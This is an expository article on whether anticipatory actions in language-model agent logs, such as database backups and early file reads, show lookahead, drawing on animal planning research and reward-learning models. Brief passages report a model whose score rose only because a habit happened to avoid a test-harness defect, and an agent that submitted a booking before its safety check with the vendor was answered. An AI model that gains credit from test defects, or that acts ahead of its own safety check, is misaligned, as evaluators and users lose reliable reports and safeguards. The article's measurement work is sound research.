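# Anticipatory and preparatory actions as evidence of lookahead in language-model agents

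## What an anticipatory action is and what it could show

An *agent* is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so developers run it in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools, runs its actions and manages its memory. The *trajectory* is the ordered log of one run, including the instructions, actions, tool results and, where the harness recorded it, the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses these terms in much the same way and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the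 model together.

Agents sometimes take actions that help only several steps later, such as reading a file whose contents they will need after an edit, or copying a database before changing it. Such actions could be a sign of *lookahead*, which means choosing an action because of a represented or evaluated consequence at a later step. They could also have other causes, and the main difficulty is distinguishing these from lookahead.

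### A run in ten steps

An invented example will fix the terms. A website cuts off its users' display names after 30 characters, and its owner asks a coding agent to allow 100. The agent's run goes like this:

1. It lists the files in the project folder.
2. It reads the configuration file, which gives the command for migrating the database. (A migration changes the structure of a database to match new code.)
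3. It opens the file that defines a user record and finds the limit of 30.
4. It writes a test that saves a 60-character name and checks that the whole name comes back. The present code would fail this test.
5. It copies the database to a second file.
6. It edits the code, raising the limit to 100.
7. It runs the migration, which hits a time limit and leaves a table half converted.
8. It puts the copy back in place of the damaged database.
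9. It runs the migration again with a longer time limit, and the migration finishes.
10. It runs the test, which passes.

Steps 2, 4 and 5 are *anticipatory actions*, which have little or no immediate use but make a later step possible, easier or safer. An anticipatory action's *payoff step* is the later step that uses what the action provided, and its *lead* is the number of actions between the two.

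| Anticipatory action | Kind | Payoff step | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, reading the configuration | Gathering information | Step 7 | 4 |
| Step 4, writing the test | Setting up a precondition | Step 10 | 5 |
| Step 5, copying the database | Saving state | Step 8 | 2 |

A *precondition* is a fact that must hold before an agent can carry out an action. Step 4 makes step 10 possible because the agent cannot run a test that does not exist. Reading the configuration helps less, since the agent could have interrupted its work at step 7 to look up the command.

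Steps 1 and 3 also gather information, but the very next action uses it. Their lead is zero, so they provide little evidence about whether the agent looks ahead.

Unlike the other two examples, the database copy was a precaution, and most precautions of this kind go unused. If the first migration had finished, no later step in the run would have used the copy, but having it would still have made step 7 safer.

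An action is called "anticipatory" because of where it occurs in the run, regardless of what happened inside the model to cause it.

### Gathering information and changing the world

The distinction between acting to learn something and acting to change something has a longer history in cognitive science. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) called an action pragmatic when its primary function is to bring a person closer to a physical goal, and epistemic when its primary function is to improve the person's thinking by making it faster, less demanding of memory or less prone to error.

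Their evidence came from Tetris, a video game in which players turn and shift falling shapes to fill rows. Players turned the shapes more often than placement required, sometimes within the first 100 milliseconds, when part of the shape was still off the screen. Turning a shape early reveals the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting does. Players were also more likely to turn a shape early when neither the visible part nor its column identified it, which is when an early turn is informative.

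In about 1% of drops, players also slid the shape to the side wall and back before dropping it. This takes time but lets players confirm that the shape is in the right column. They did it mainly before long drops, where the column is easier to misjudge. Intermediate players dropped shapes from about 13 rows up on average, and from about 19 when they had first slid the shape to the wall.

Anyone who infers lookahead from an agent's log reasons similarly that, because an action appears where it would help later, the later benefit must explain it. The Tetris data support only part of that inference. In interviews, no player reported noticing that different shapes enter in different columns, although the players' early rotations were sensitive to the column. Kirsh and Maglio also allowed that epistemic procedures "may be cached", meaning stored and reused without fresh thought. An action can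 therefore reliably help a later step even if the agent doesn't evaluate that step when it acts.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, applies the distinction to language-model agents. It distinguishes between acquiring missing evidence (a search, a clarifying question), transforming evidence that is present in an awkward form, and probing, in which the agent creates a situation to see the response. For example, an agent in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, can probe whether a material conducts electricity by building a circuit with it. Step 2 of the invented run is an acquisition. Running the new test before the edit, to confirm that it fails, would have been a probe.

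They also restate a familiar rule from decision theory for when such an action is worth taking. Let *I* be the agent's present evidence, *I*ₑ its evidence after an epistemic action *e*, *V* the expected value of the later decision given some body of evidence, and *c*(*e*) the cost of the action. The agent should pick the *e* that maximises

E[*V*(*I*ₑ) | *I*, *e*] − *c*(*e*),

where one of the options is to do nothing further and commit now, at no cost. Suppose a guessed migration command would be wrong three times in ten, and a wrong one costs ten minutes. Reading the configuration file then saves three minutes on average and costs a few seconds. An agent that worked this out before step 2 would be looking ahead in the full sense, because the value of a later decision enters the choice. An agent that always opens configuration files first would do the same thing with no such calculation.

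The two vocabularies do not exactly match the three kinds of preparation in the table. From here on, an *information-gathering action* is one that changes what the agent knows and leaves the task's state unchanged. This is narrower than "epistemic". Kirsh and Maglio count sorting nuts and bolts before an assembly job as epistemic because it shortens the later search, but it also rearranges the workbench, so here it counts as setting up a condition. Copying the database fits neither of their categories well, because it brings the name limit no closer to 100 and gives the agent no new information. Some actions fit both. For example, turning a Tetris shape towards its final position also helps the player recognise it.

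Liu and colleagues warn that an action's surface form does not show its purpose, and this applies to all three kinds. They want logs to record the pending decision, the evidence before and after the action, and the change in evidence that the agent expected, none of which appears in a bare list of tool calls.

### Why the agent might have prepared

The agent may have copied the database because it evaluated what could happen at step 7, but there are four rival explanations.

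- A *learned habit*: past training attached the response "copy the database" to a present cue, such as a request that mentions a migration, and the agent carries it out without evaluating the later step.
- An explicit instruction: the system prompt or a file in the project tells the agent to back up data before any migration.
- An automatic function of the harness: the software takes a copy before every risky command, and the copy appears in the log although the model never chose it.
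- Coincidence: the agent did the thing for an unrelated reason, or for none, and a later step happened to benefit.

Some of these explanations are easier to check than others. An investigator can look for an instruction in the prompt and for an automatic copy in the harness code. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* counts the instructions as part of the harness, so these may be in the same place. Coincidence becomes implausible when the agent makes the same preparation in many runs but not in those where it would be useless. Habit is much harder to rule out because it leaves no separate mark in the log, and training on runs in which preparation helped would produce the habits that look most like foresight.

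More than one explanation can apply to the same action. An agent told to "be careful with data" might still have to look ahead to see that step 7 is the dangerous one, because the instruction does not specify when to make a copy.

### Two positions

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy, in which the model takes the action that scores best locally at each step and delayed consequences cannot change its early choices. They tested this on questions that a model answers by moving through a network of linked facts, where some first moves were traps that scored well immediately but led to poor outcomes. The greedy policy took the trap in 55.6% of cases, compared with 17.8% for a planner that simulated possible futures and used their outcomes to revise the value of the first move.

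On this view, an agent should rarely prepare. Copying a database before editing it doesn't bring the task closer to completion, so the edit scores higher on any measure of immediate progress.

The main weakness of Wang and colleagues' experiment is that it doesn't establish whether a model left to reason in its own words chooses greedily. They define their greedy baseline as the policy that picks the action with the highest immediate score, so the experiment measures how much greedy choice hurts performance. It also used LLaMA 3.1 and the GPT-4o family, which are old by late-2026 standards, and most of the tests used deterministic environments with every option laid out.

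The formal argument also leaves a gap, because it is a worst-case proof. It shows that for any fixed local score that ranks one action above another, there is an environment in which following the score earns nothing. But training can build later value into the score for the environments the model usually meets. If copying a database before a migration has come to score highly in its own right, a perfectly greedy agent will copy it and look like a planner from outside, which is the habit explanation in formal terms.

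*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) provides a different piece of evidence for short-sightedness. Its agents could call a simulator to preview an action before taking it. Many were reluctant to do so even where the preview helped, and the reluctance grew with the scale or capability of the model. This fits poorly with the view that stronger agents are more careful about the future. But an agent that doesn't call the simulator may still predict outcomes internally, and the same paper describes models as over-trusting their own inaccurate reasoning, which at least suggests that they did some reasoning about outcomes.

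The opposing position is that preparation in long runs suggests some forward evaluation. A policy that ignores delayed consequences would not be expected to prepare more often when preparation is useful, yet some agents do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in small text-based mazes. The agent collected a key in 100% of runs when a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and in 17% when there was no door but the key remained.

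The drop from 100% to 17% is evidence against the agent being attracted to keys regardless of whether there is a door. The remaining 17% does show some attraction, and 75% of the agent's suboptimal moves in the doorless maze went towards the useless key. The drop could reflect either lookahead or a habit of fetching keys when a door is visible. The prompt also explained what keys and doors do.

An agent sometimes explicitly compares possible futures in its written reasoning, whereas its actions alone can only suggest that it did so. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of an agent making a group reservation. Without being prompted by an outside prediction, the agent considered checking with the vendor before authorising the booking and judged this "an extra round trip but safer". It then decided that going ahead was sound and submitted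 the booking while its question to the vendor was still unanswered. The log therefore contains an explicit evaluation of a later step but no matching preparation. Whether the text reflects what drove the choice is a separate question, but if it does, counting preparatory actions can miss lookahead as well as overstate it.

### Why success rates cannot settle the matter

An agent's success rate is not enough to show whether it looks ahead. Wang and colleagues compared methods in ALFWorld, a text-based household in which the agent has to find and use objects. Their explicit planner completed 77.8% of tasks, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which they classify as having only partial lookahead, completed 77.4%. With 200 tasks per method, the gap is less than one task. Training can apparently produce about the same success rate as planning during the run, so we can't tell from the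 success rate which of the two an agent relied on. Wang and colleagues note that success rate reflects only the final outcome, and they also track the first irreversible error.

An agent can also succeed by luck. In the invented run, one that skipped step 5 would still have succeeded whenever the first migration happened to finish.

Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* retells a case from an Anthropic engineer in which a newer model seemed to have improved on a test involving database queries. The model had picked up a habit of adding LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a query returns, and these happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. When the engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. Someone reading the log might well have taken the clauses for foresight about oversized results.

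The maze experiment illustrates the same point with cleaner numbers. Arghal and colleagues recorded success in 100% of runs with the door and 98.9% without it, so the success rate barely reflects that the agent sometimes collected a key it didn't need. The pickup rate does show this, but only because they ran the maze both with and without the door.

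## How a learned habit can produce preparation

Psychologists who study animals have long argued over whether an animal that prepares for a later need must think about that need. Animals cannot describe their reasons, so researchers on both sides have had to spell out what a habit can produce. Much of their work also applies to language-model agents.

### The breakfast room

Many birds in the crow family cache food, hiding it and returning for it later. Caching always serves the future, but an inborn urge to hide food would be enough to produce it. A harder test is whether a bird adjusts its caching to a need it does not have yet.

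In 2007 Nicola Clayton's group at the University of Cambridge reported such a test with eight California scrub-jays. According to Science News' *Bird Plans*, the birds' housing had two side rooms. On some mornings the researchers shut a bird in one room for two hours without breakfast, and on other mornings in the other room, where there was food. All food in this phase was powdered, so the birds could not cache it. On the evening of the sixth day, without warning, the researchers gave the birds whole pine nuts and access to both rooms. *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) reports that the birds cached about 16.3 items on average in the room without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other (*p* = 0.02).

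The experiment was designed to rule out two simpler explanations. The birds had eaten by the evening, so present hunger could not explain why they stocked the bare room. They had also never cached in either room during the experiment, so no reward could have taught them to cache in the bare one. Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, told Science News that the results "unambiguously" met the criteria for planning.

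Shettleworth also suggested an explanation that the design does not rule out. A jay may tend to cache a food wherever it has rarely found that food before, which spreads its stores and protects them from thieves. This *compensatory caching* requires a record of the past but no expectation about the next day. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the breakfast-room test, because the room that had been empty before would also be empty the next day.

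To separate them, Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, devised a schedule in which the past and the future pointed to different rooms. Clayton was a co-author. In the second of their two experiments, Eurasian jays visited one of three rooms each morning in a fixed rotation and found food every other day. Birds that started with food had this schedule:

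| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |
| Food | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

On day 9, a few hours after the last visit, each bird received whole nuts and could cache them in all three rooms. Room B had held food on only one of three visits, so a bird that compensates for past shortages should cache there. A bird that plans for the next morning should cache in room A, because it would be there without food on day 10.

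The six birds did not clearly show either planning or compensatory caching. Three of them spread their nuts almost evenly, and one of these hid 9, 8 and 8. The researchers divided a total probability of 1 among the candidate explanations. The model in which the room made no difference received 0.72, compensatory caching 0.16 and planning 0.002. The first experiment, which used two kinds of food, also supported neither hypothesis. Its best model, with a probability of 0.997, assumed that each bird followed its own taste in food and ignored the room.

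This is only weak evidence against planning in jays. Each bird had a single test trial, and a schedule that changes every day may be too hard for jays to track or too unlike anything in their lives. Still, the experiment could have distinguished planning from compensation, and the birds did not behave as planning predicts. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, note that Canada jays did not show the scrub-jays' preference either.

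A learning rule can also produce the original breakfast-room result. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) simulates birds that get hungry, remember their caches and learn from reward, but cannot plan. Being hungry near a possible caching site slowly strengthens a bird's tendency to cache there. A simulated jay that has spent several hungry mornings in the bare room will therefore hide more food in it, without any expectation about the next morning.

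The researchers applied the model to 28 published experiments, and a version with explicit planning did no better. However, they fitted the model to each experiment separately, and a single set of parameters could not capture the differences between experiments. The simulations therefore show that association can produce each result, but not that one fixed mechanism produced them all.

### How an early action gains value from later food

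Jays may have instincts specific to hiding food, so tool choice is a better case for studying learned habits. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, asked how much of the apparent planning with tools in apes and ravens can be produced by ordinary reward learning.

In Lind's model an animal perceives a stimulus *S*, performs a behaviour *B* and then perceives a new stimulus *S*′. Each stimulus has an inborn value *u*, which is positive for food and zero for a stone. The animal also stores two kinds of learned value: *v*(*S*→*B*), the value of responding to *S* with *B*, and *w*(*S*), the value of the stimulus *S* itself. After each event both change:

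Δ*v*(*S*→*B*) = α[*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *v*(*S*→*B*)]

Δ*w*(*S*) = α[*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *w*(*S*)]

Both equations move a stored number part of the way towards the value of whatever came next, and the learning rate α sets how far. Under the second equation, a stimulus that regularly precedes food becomes rewarding in itself, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. In Lind's example, a rabbit that has often heard a click before being fed will work for the click alone.

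Suppose an animal sees a tool, takes it, arrives at an apparatus, uses the tool on it and gets food. In Lind's simulations, the food is worth 6, α is 0.2 and every *v* starts at 1. To simplify calculation by hand, this example starts every *w* at 0 and ignores Lind's small penalty for each behaviour.

On the first trial, taking the tool leads to an apparatus that has no value yet, so the value of taking the tool changes by 0.2 × (0 − 1), from 1 to 0.8. Using the tool leads to food, so the value of using it rises by 0.2 × (6 − 1), from 1 to 2. The value of the apparatus rises by 0.2 × 6, from 0 to 1.2.

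On the second trial, taking the tool leads to an apparatus now worth 1.2. The value of taking the tool rises by 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.8), to 0.88, so the food has begun to affect an action two steps before it. The tool itself gains 0.24 in value.

| After trial | Value of taking the tool | Value of the tool itself | Value of using the tool | Value of the apparatus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
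| 2 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 2.80 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.62 | 3.44 | 2.93 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 5.46 | 5.36 |

With further practice all four numbers approach 6. The animal picks each behaviour with a probability proportional to exp(β*v*), where β is 1 in Lind's simulations. Given a choice between the tool and a small piece of food worth 2, it takes the tool about 30% of the time after three trials and about 86% after ten. After ten trials, then, it usually gives up food in front of it for better food later. This looks like self-control, but the model contains no representation of the later food. A delay between taking the tool and using it makes little difference, because the learned values are long-term memories.

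The result depends on the second equation. Without it, the apparatus never gains any value, so the value of taking the tool keeps falling, from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51. When Lind ran this reduced model, the simulated animals did not learn to choose the tool, and the simulated ravens increasingly chose the small food instead. An experiment can therefore rule out the simplest kind of reward learning without ruling out reward learning in general, which Lind thinks researchers often miss.

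### What the simulations reproduced

Lind simulated two well-known experiments, with 500 simulated animals in each.

In the first study, which Mulcahy and Call published in 2006, orangutans and bonobos learned to use a tube or a hook to get a reward from an apparatus. The researchers then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the useful tool and three useless objects. The ape left the room and came back 1 or 14 hours later. The apparatus was then unblocked, so an ape that had chosen the useful tool could use it to get the reward.

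The second was Kabadayi and Osvath's 2017 experiment with ravens. The birds learned to put a stone into an apparatus and to trade a bottle cap with a person for food. They then had to choose the useful object 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use it. In some tests, the options included a small piece of food.

The simulated animals chose the useful objects well above chance. Like the real apes, the simulated apes improved over the first two experiments and did worse in the third, which switched from the tube to the hook. The simulated ravens, like the real ones, succeeded more often than the apes, which Lind attributes partly to training. The ravens had 35 practice trials with the bottle cap, and before the tests they had handled the useless objects without getting any reward. The apes had less practice, and none with the useless objects. In the bottle-cap tests, the simulated ravens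 almost never took the small food.

The simulation matched some results less well. The simulated ravens did worse than the real ones with the stone, perhaps because the real birds had grown up among people and knew many objects and experimental set-ups. In the bottle-cap test that added the small food, the real ravens' performance fell more than the simulated ravens' did.

The model fit Mulcahy and Call's fourth experiment worst. In that experiment, designed to rule out reward learning, an ape that brought the hook back received food without using the hook. Mulcahy and Call argued that worse performance here than when the apes could use the tool would suggest planning. The apes brought the hook back in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the model predicted.

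Lind replies that the link between carrying the hook and getting food was also harder to learn in this version, and that a larger penalty for carrying it would bring the simulation closer to the data. Adjusting a parameter after seeing the result is not a strong defence, but the data are also limited, since two of the four apes never attempted the problem.

*Great apes can defer exchange* reports an experiment in which chimpanzees and orangutans selected an object and traded it for food after a considerable delay. Its discussion includes the similar caveat that, after so much training, the apes may have picked the object simply as "a heavily reinforced stimulus".

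### The reply from defenders of planning

In a reply to earlier critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what one can currently sense, in domains for which one has no inborn predisposition. Lind accepts this definition and points out that his model satisfies it. His simulated ravens choose a stone for its learned value while the food is out of sight, and they have no inborn preference for stones. A learned habit can therefore count as planning under a definition based only on behaviour, although Lind also says that his model cannot simulate different outcomes.

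A better reply is to change the experiment. Davies and Clayton cite a preregistered version of the "spoon test" on New Caledonian crows, which Clayton designed with Thomas Suddendorf, who had long argued that only humans have this kind of foresight. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* explains that an animal in such a test first sees an apparatus. Later, in a different place and without cues from the situation to prompt it, the animal must collect a suitable tool and keep it for possible future use.

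Davies and Clayton report that the crows prepared for different possible futures, and that the experiment included controls for simple association, which the ape experiments lacked. They regard it as some of the strongest evidence for planning in animals, but describe the field as highly controversial.

Pendleton and Clayton likewise emphasise that the crows changed their choices when the conditions they could expect changed. This is harder for Lind's model to explain than a single correct choice, because a stored value does not change until the animal has new experience. The model might still explain it, because the cues in the new conditions may have values of their own. Lind's simulations also do not cover the breakfast room, and he says that caching birds are beyond the scope of his model because they probably rely on inherited specialisations.

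*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* argues more broadly that association alone cannot explain what birds do. One of its examples is that chicks can, without practice, get around a barrier by first moving away from what they want. But this is weak evidence of planning, because an inborn detour response, like a learned one, could work without the chick evaluating a later step.

The animal research has not settled the general question, but Lind's simulations show that reward learning alone could produce a record of well-timed preparation. Lind claims only that nobody can rule out this explanation for the two experiments he simulated.

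### Learning to prepare by imitation

A language model can learn the same kind of habit from text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it written by people. The collection includes installation guides, command histories and forum answers in which somebody copies a database before changing it. Some of these people were looking ahead, some had lost a database before, and others had copied the command from another guide.

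Suppose that 70 of every 100 documents that announce a database migration continue with a backup command. If the model gives the backup a probability of *p*, its average prediction error, or loss, on these documents is

−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*).

This is smallest when *p* = 0.7. If developers connect this model to a real terminal and it chooses commands with the same probabilities, it will make a backup before about 70% of migrations. Training only required it to match how often backups follow migration announcements.

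A habit of this kind can vary with context. If people in the training data usually skip the backup for test databases, the model can learn that too. It might then back up 95% of live databases and 10% of test databases. This would look like good judgement about which data matter, but the model could be responding only to the word "test".

### Learning to prepare from the reward for a whole run

Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning. In a common version, the agent attempts a task several times and a program scores each finished run. Training then makes the actions in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely.

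In an invented example, an agent runs the migration task eight times and makes a backup in four of those runs. A successful run receives a reward of 1 and a failed run receives 0. The average reward over the eight runs is 0.5, which serves as the baseline. A run's *advantage* is its reward minus this baseline, so it is +0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure.

| | Runs | Successes | Average reward | Average advantage |
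|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a backup | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Without a backup | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Suppose a single number θ controls whether the agent makes a backup, with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so the agent makes one half the time. With a step size of 1, the standard update adds the advantage times (1 − *p*) to θ after a run with a backup, and subtracts the advantage times *p* after a run without one. Runs with a backup raise θ by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 on average. Runs without one also raise it by 0.125 on average, because their average advantage is −0.25 and subtracting a negative number raises θ. The average update therefore raises θ to 0.125 and the probability of a backup from 50% to about 53%. If the success rates stayed the same, a little under 30 such updates would raise the probability to 90%.

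This calculation does not simulate a failed migration or establish that the backup helped. If the agent also set a longer time limit in the runs with a backup, and the time limit prevented the failures, training would still reinforce both actions. An action that occurred in all eight runs, such as listing the files, would have an average advantage of zero, so training would not reinforce it.

Chance can also strengthen a useless precaution in a single small batch. If backups made no difference and four of the eight runs succeeded, at least three of the successes would fall among the backup runs in 17 of 70 equally likely arrangements, or about 24% of the time. Such coincidences tend to cancel out over many batches.

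In Lind's model, value moves back one step per trial, so the first action in a long chain gains no value for several trials. With whole-run reward, every action in a run receives the same advantage, so a backup made 40 actions before it becomes useful is strengthened in the same update as one made two actions before. A long delay between preparation and benefit is therefore not, by itself, evidence against the habit explanation, although longer runs give other actions more opportunity to affect the result.

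Training on whole-run reward is therefore one way to build later value into the scores of a greedy agent like the one Wang and colleagues describe. However, we cannot infer from the training method what the trained agent does internally. We know that Lind's simulated animals do not look ahead because they store only the two kinds of learned value, but a large neural network is not limited in this way. The update strengthens any internal process that leads to a backup. The eight runs would look identical whether that process was a response to the word "migration" or a prediction that the migration may leave a table half converted.

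### What happens when the later need changes

Brea and colleagues distinguish two approaches to reinforcement learning. In the *model-free* approach, experience directly changes the tendencies that select actions. An agent that chooses by stored value works this way. In the *model-based* approach, which an agent follows when it chooses by simulation, experience builds up knowledge of what each action leads to, and the learner can use this knowledge to plan when it has to choose.

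Suppose a migration fails three times in ten. Copying the database takes two minutes, restoring the copy takes one, and rebuilding lost data without a copy takes an hour. An agent that simulates the outcomes expects to lose 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes without a copy and 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.3 minutes with one, so it makes the copy. If it then learns that the database is disposable, it stops making copies immediately, because the expected loss without one is now zero. An agent that relies on stored value keeps making copies as long as its cue is present.

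In Lind's equations, a stored value can persist for many trials after the reward is gone. If taking the tool is worth 6 to a fully trained animal and the apparatus is empty from then on, the value of taking the tool is still 6 after the first unrewarded trial, because the apparatus still had its old value when the animal reached it. The value of taking the tool drops to 5.76 after the second trial and takes 11 trials to fall below 2, the value of the small food. An animal that saw somebody empty the apparatus, and that simulated what would follow, could leave the tool behind on the first trial.

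Unlike these animals, language-model agents usually are not retrained while they work, so making useless backups would not weaken the habit during a run. However, the record of those backups in the model's input could act as a new cue.

| Change in the later need | Choice by stored value | Choice by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The need disappears but the familiar cue remains: the migration runs on a disposable database | The agent still makes a backup | The agent skips the backup |
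| A new need arises without a familiar cue: this migration also deletes the key that decrypts the old records | The agent copies the database but not the key | The agent copies both |
| The need and a familiar cue change together: the database has "test" in its name | The agent skips the backup | The agent skips the backup |

The predictions in the first row are less reliable than they look. An agent that simulates outcomes may still copy a disposable database if copying takes almost no effort or if it doubts that the database is disposable. The maze agent that Arghal and colleagues tested partly fits the first row, since it sometimes collected a key it did not need. It did so more often when a door was in view, which fits the third row.

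The second row is the most informative for experiments on agents, because a habit of copying databases would not lead an agent to save a key. But this holds only if the agent has not already learned to save keys in similar situations. Kabadayi and Osvath could count their ravens' practice trials with a bottle cap, whereas investigators can rarely rule out a similar case in a language model's training text.

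## Marking anticipatory actions in a log

Logs rarely record how an action relates to the later steps it helps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence in agent runs, notes that a log can show that a tool call occurred without showing whether its output changed the agent's plan. An investigator therefore has to reconstruct the connection.

### The procedure

1. Translate each tool call into a common action type, such as reading, searching, editing or testing.
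2. Record what each action read, changed or created.
3. Link each action to every later step that uses its product.
4. Compute the lead, counting up to the first step that uses the product.
5. Remove actions that the harness performed or the instructions demanded.
6. Judge whether the action had an immediate use that already explains it.

The translation is necessary because harnesses record the same action differently. One agent opens a file with a viewing tool, and another prints it with the shell command `cat`. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts shell commands into five types (read, search, edit, test and miscellaneous) by their names and their observed effects on the project. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) uses ten types, and its rules agreed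 with a panel of language models on the main type of 82.4% of sampled actions.

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) converts the logs of three agents into sequences of thoughts, actions and results. Putting the thoughts in a separate column lets an investigator mark the actions first and then compare them with the agent's written plans.

Linking requires a rule for what counts as a use. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, match names. Let *K*(*e*) be the set of names that identify a product *e* of step *j*, such as its file name, web address or storage number, and let *R*ᵢ be the names that appear in the request at step *i*. They draw a link when

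*K*(*e*) ∩ *R*ᵢ ≠ ∅ and *j* < *i*,

which means that a later request mentions at least one of the product's names. Looser matches, such as a shared search term, go on a separate list of candidates. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) applies a stricter rule that also requires the match to be unique, so a file name that could refer to two different files creates no link.

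Even an exact match between two steps does not prove that the later step used the result of the earlier one. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) classifies each link as observed in the log, declared by extra logging, or inferred from an assumption. An observed link shows only that two steps accessed the same resource. For example, the agent may have read a file at step 2 but edited it at step 9 from a guess, without using what it had read.

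When several earlier steps touched the same file, Zhao usually links the later step to the most recent of them. This also suits marking anticipatory actions, because if an agent reads a configuration file early and opens it again just before using it, the first reading probably helped little.

For step 5, the investigator has to read more than the main prompt. In one version of the harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the shell tool's description includes an instruction to read a file back after changing it. Projects can also contain instruction files for agents, and *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents ran more tests and read more files when such a file was present. An action should be removed only if an instruction specifies that action, so a general request for care is not sufficient.

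One can test an action for immediate use by imagining that the run ends right after the agent's next action. If the tested action would still have been worth taking, its immediate use is enough to explain it.

### A second invented run

A museum's website garbles the accented letters in its exhibit titles. The museum asks an agent to fix the script that builds the catalogue page and then publish the new page. The system prompt tells the agent to read the contributor guide before changing any code, and the harness saves a snapshot of the project before the first edit.

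The agent's call at step 11 contains two actions, which the table lists separately. The lead includes only the agent's own actions, so it leaves out step 6.

| Action | Product | Later use | Lead | Immediate use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the project folder | File names | Step 2 | 0 | Finding the guide | Not anticipatory |
| 2. Read the contributor guide | The command that runs the tests | Step 10 | 6 | None | Exclude: instruction |
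| 3. Print all 20 source files | The script's code; the live page's location | Steps 7 and 11 | 2 and 6 | Finding the fault | False positive |
| 4. Run the old script, sending its output to `old.html` | A copy of the old page | Step 9 | 3 | None | Anticipatory |
| 5. Read the script's test file | The existing tests | Step 8 | 1 | Perhaps guiding the edit | Ambiguous |
| 6. Save a snapshot (harness) | The snapshot | None | – | – | Exclude: harness |
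| 7. Edit the script | The corrected script | Step 9 | 1 | Making the requested fix | Not anticipatory |
| 8. Add a test for accented titles | The new test | Step 10 | 1 | Completing the fix | Not anticipatory |
| 9. Compare the new script's output with `old.html` | A list of differences | None | – | Checking the fix | Not anticipatory |
| 10. Run the tests | The results | None | – | Checking the fix | Not anticipatory |
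| 11a. Copy the live page | A backup | None | – | None | Unused precaution |
| 11b. Publish the new page | The new live page | Step 12 | 0 | Completing the task | Not anticipatory |
| 12. Open the live page | The page's contents | None | – | Checking the result | Not anticipatory |

Step 4 is clearly anticipatory. The agent sent the output straight to a file, so it learned nothing from the output at the time, and no action used the file until step 9. The agent also had to save the old page before step 7, because the edited script no longer produced it. The agent may still have saved the page out of habit.

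Step 5 is ambiguous. The agent changed the test file at step 8, which gives an observed link with a lead of 1. But the existing tests also describe what the script should do, and the agent may have wanted that information for the edit it made next. Because the log fits both readings, the step best belongs in a separate "ambiguous" category, and the investigator can report the count with and without that category.

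Step 3 is the false positive, even though one of its links has twice the lead of the clear case. The agent printed every source file to find the fault, and one happened to contain the live page's location, which the agent needed at step 11.

Unlike the test in the earlier migration run, step 8 comes after the edit and is an ordinary part of a finished fix.

If the only requirement were a lead of at least 1, steps 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 would all count. The full procedure keeps only one of these six and leaves another uncertain. It also marks the backup at step 11, which the simple rule misses.

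### The minimum lead and unused precautions

A minimum lead of 1 excludes only actions whose product the next action uses. In the museum run, raising the minimum to 2 would remove the ambiguous case, and raising it to 4 would also remove the clear case but keep the false positive. A high minimum therefore doesn't protect against accidental links, so it is safer to use a low one, report the count at several minimums and rely on the other checks.

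The lead also depends on how many actions an agent puts in each tool call. With the same harness and 110 tasks, Badertdinov and Golubev counted an average of 24.4 tool calls per run for GPT-5.4 and 12.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Leads measured in calls would tend to be shorter for GPT-5.6 Sol even if both models prepared equally well. Splitting each call into its separate actions, as at step 11, reduces this problem.

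The backup at step 11 has no payoff step and so no lead, but it should still count, since even an unused precaution makes a risky step safer. Counting only the backups that an agent restores would partly measure how often things go wrong. Suppose two agents each make a backup in all 100 of their runs, and publishing fails in 5 of one agent's runs and 30 of the other's. The second agent would appear to prepare six times as often.

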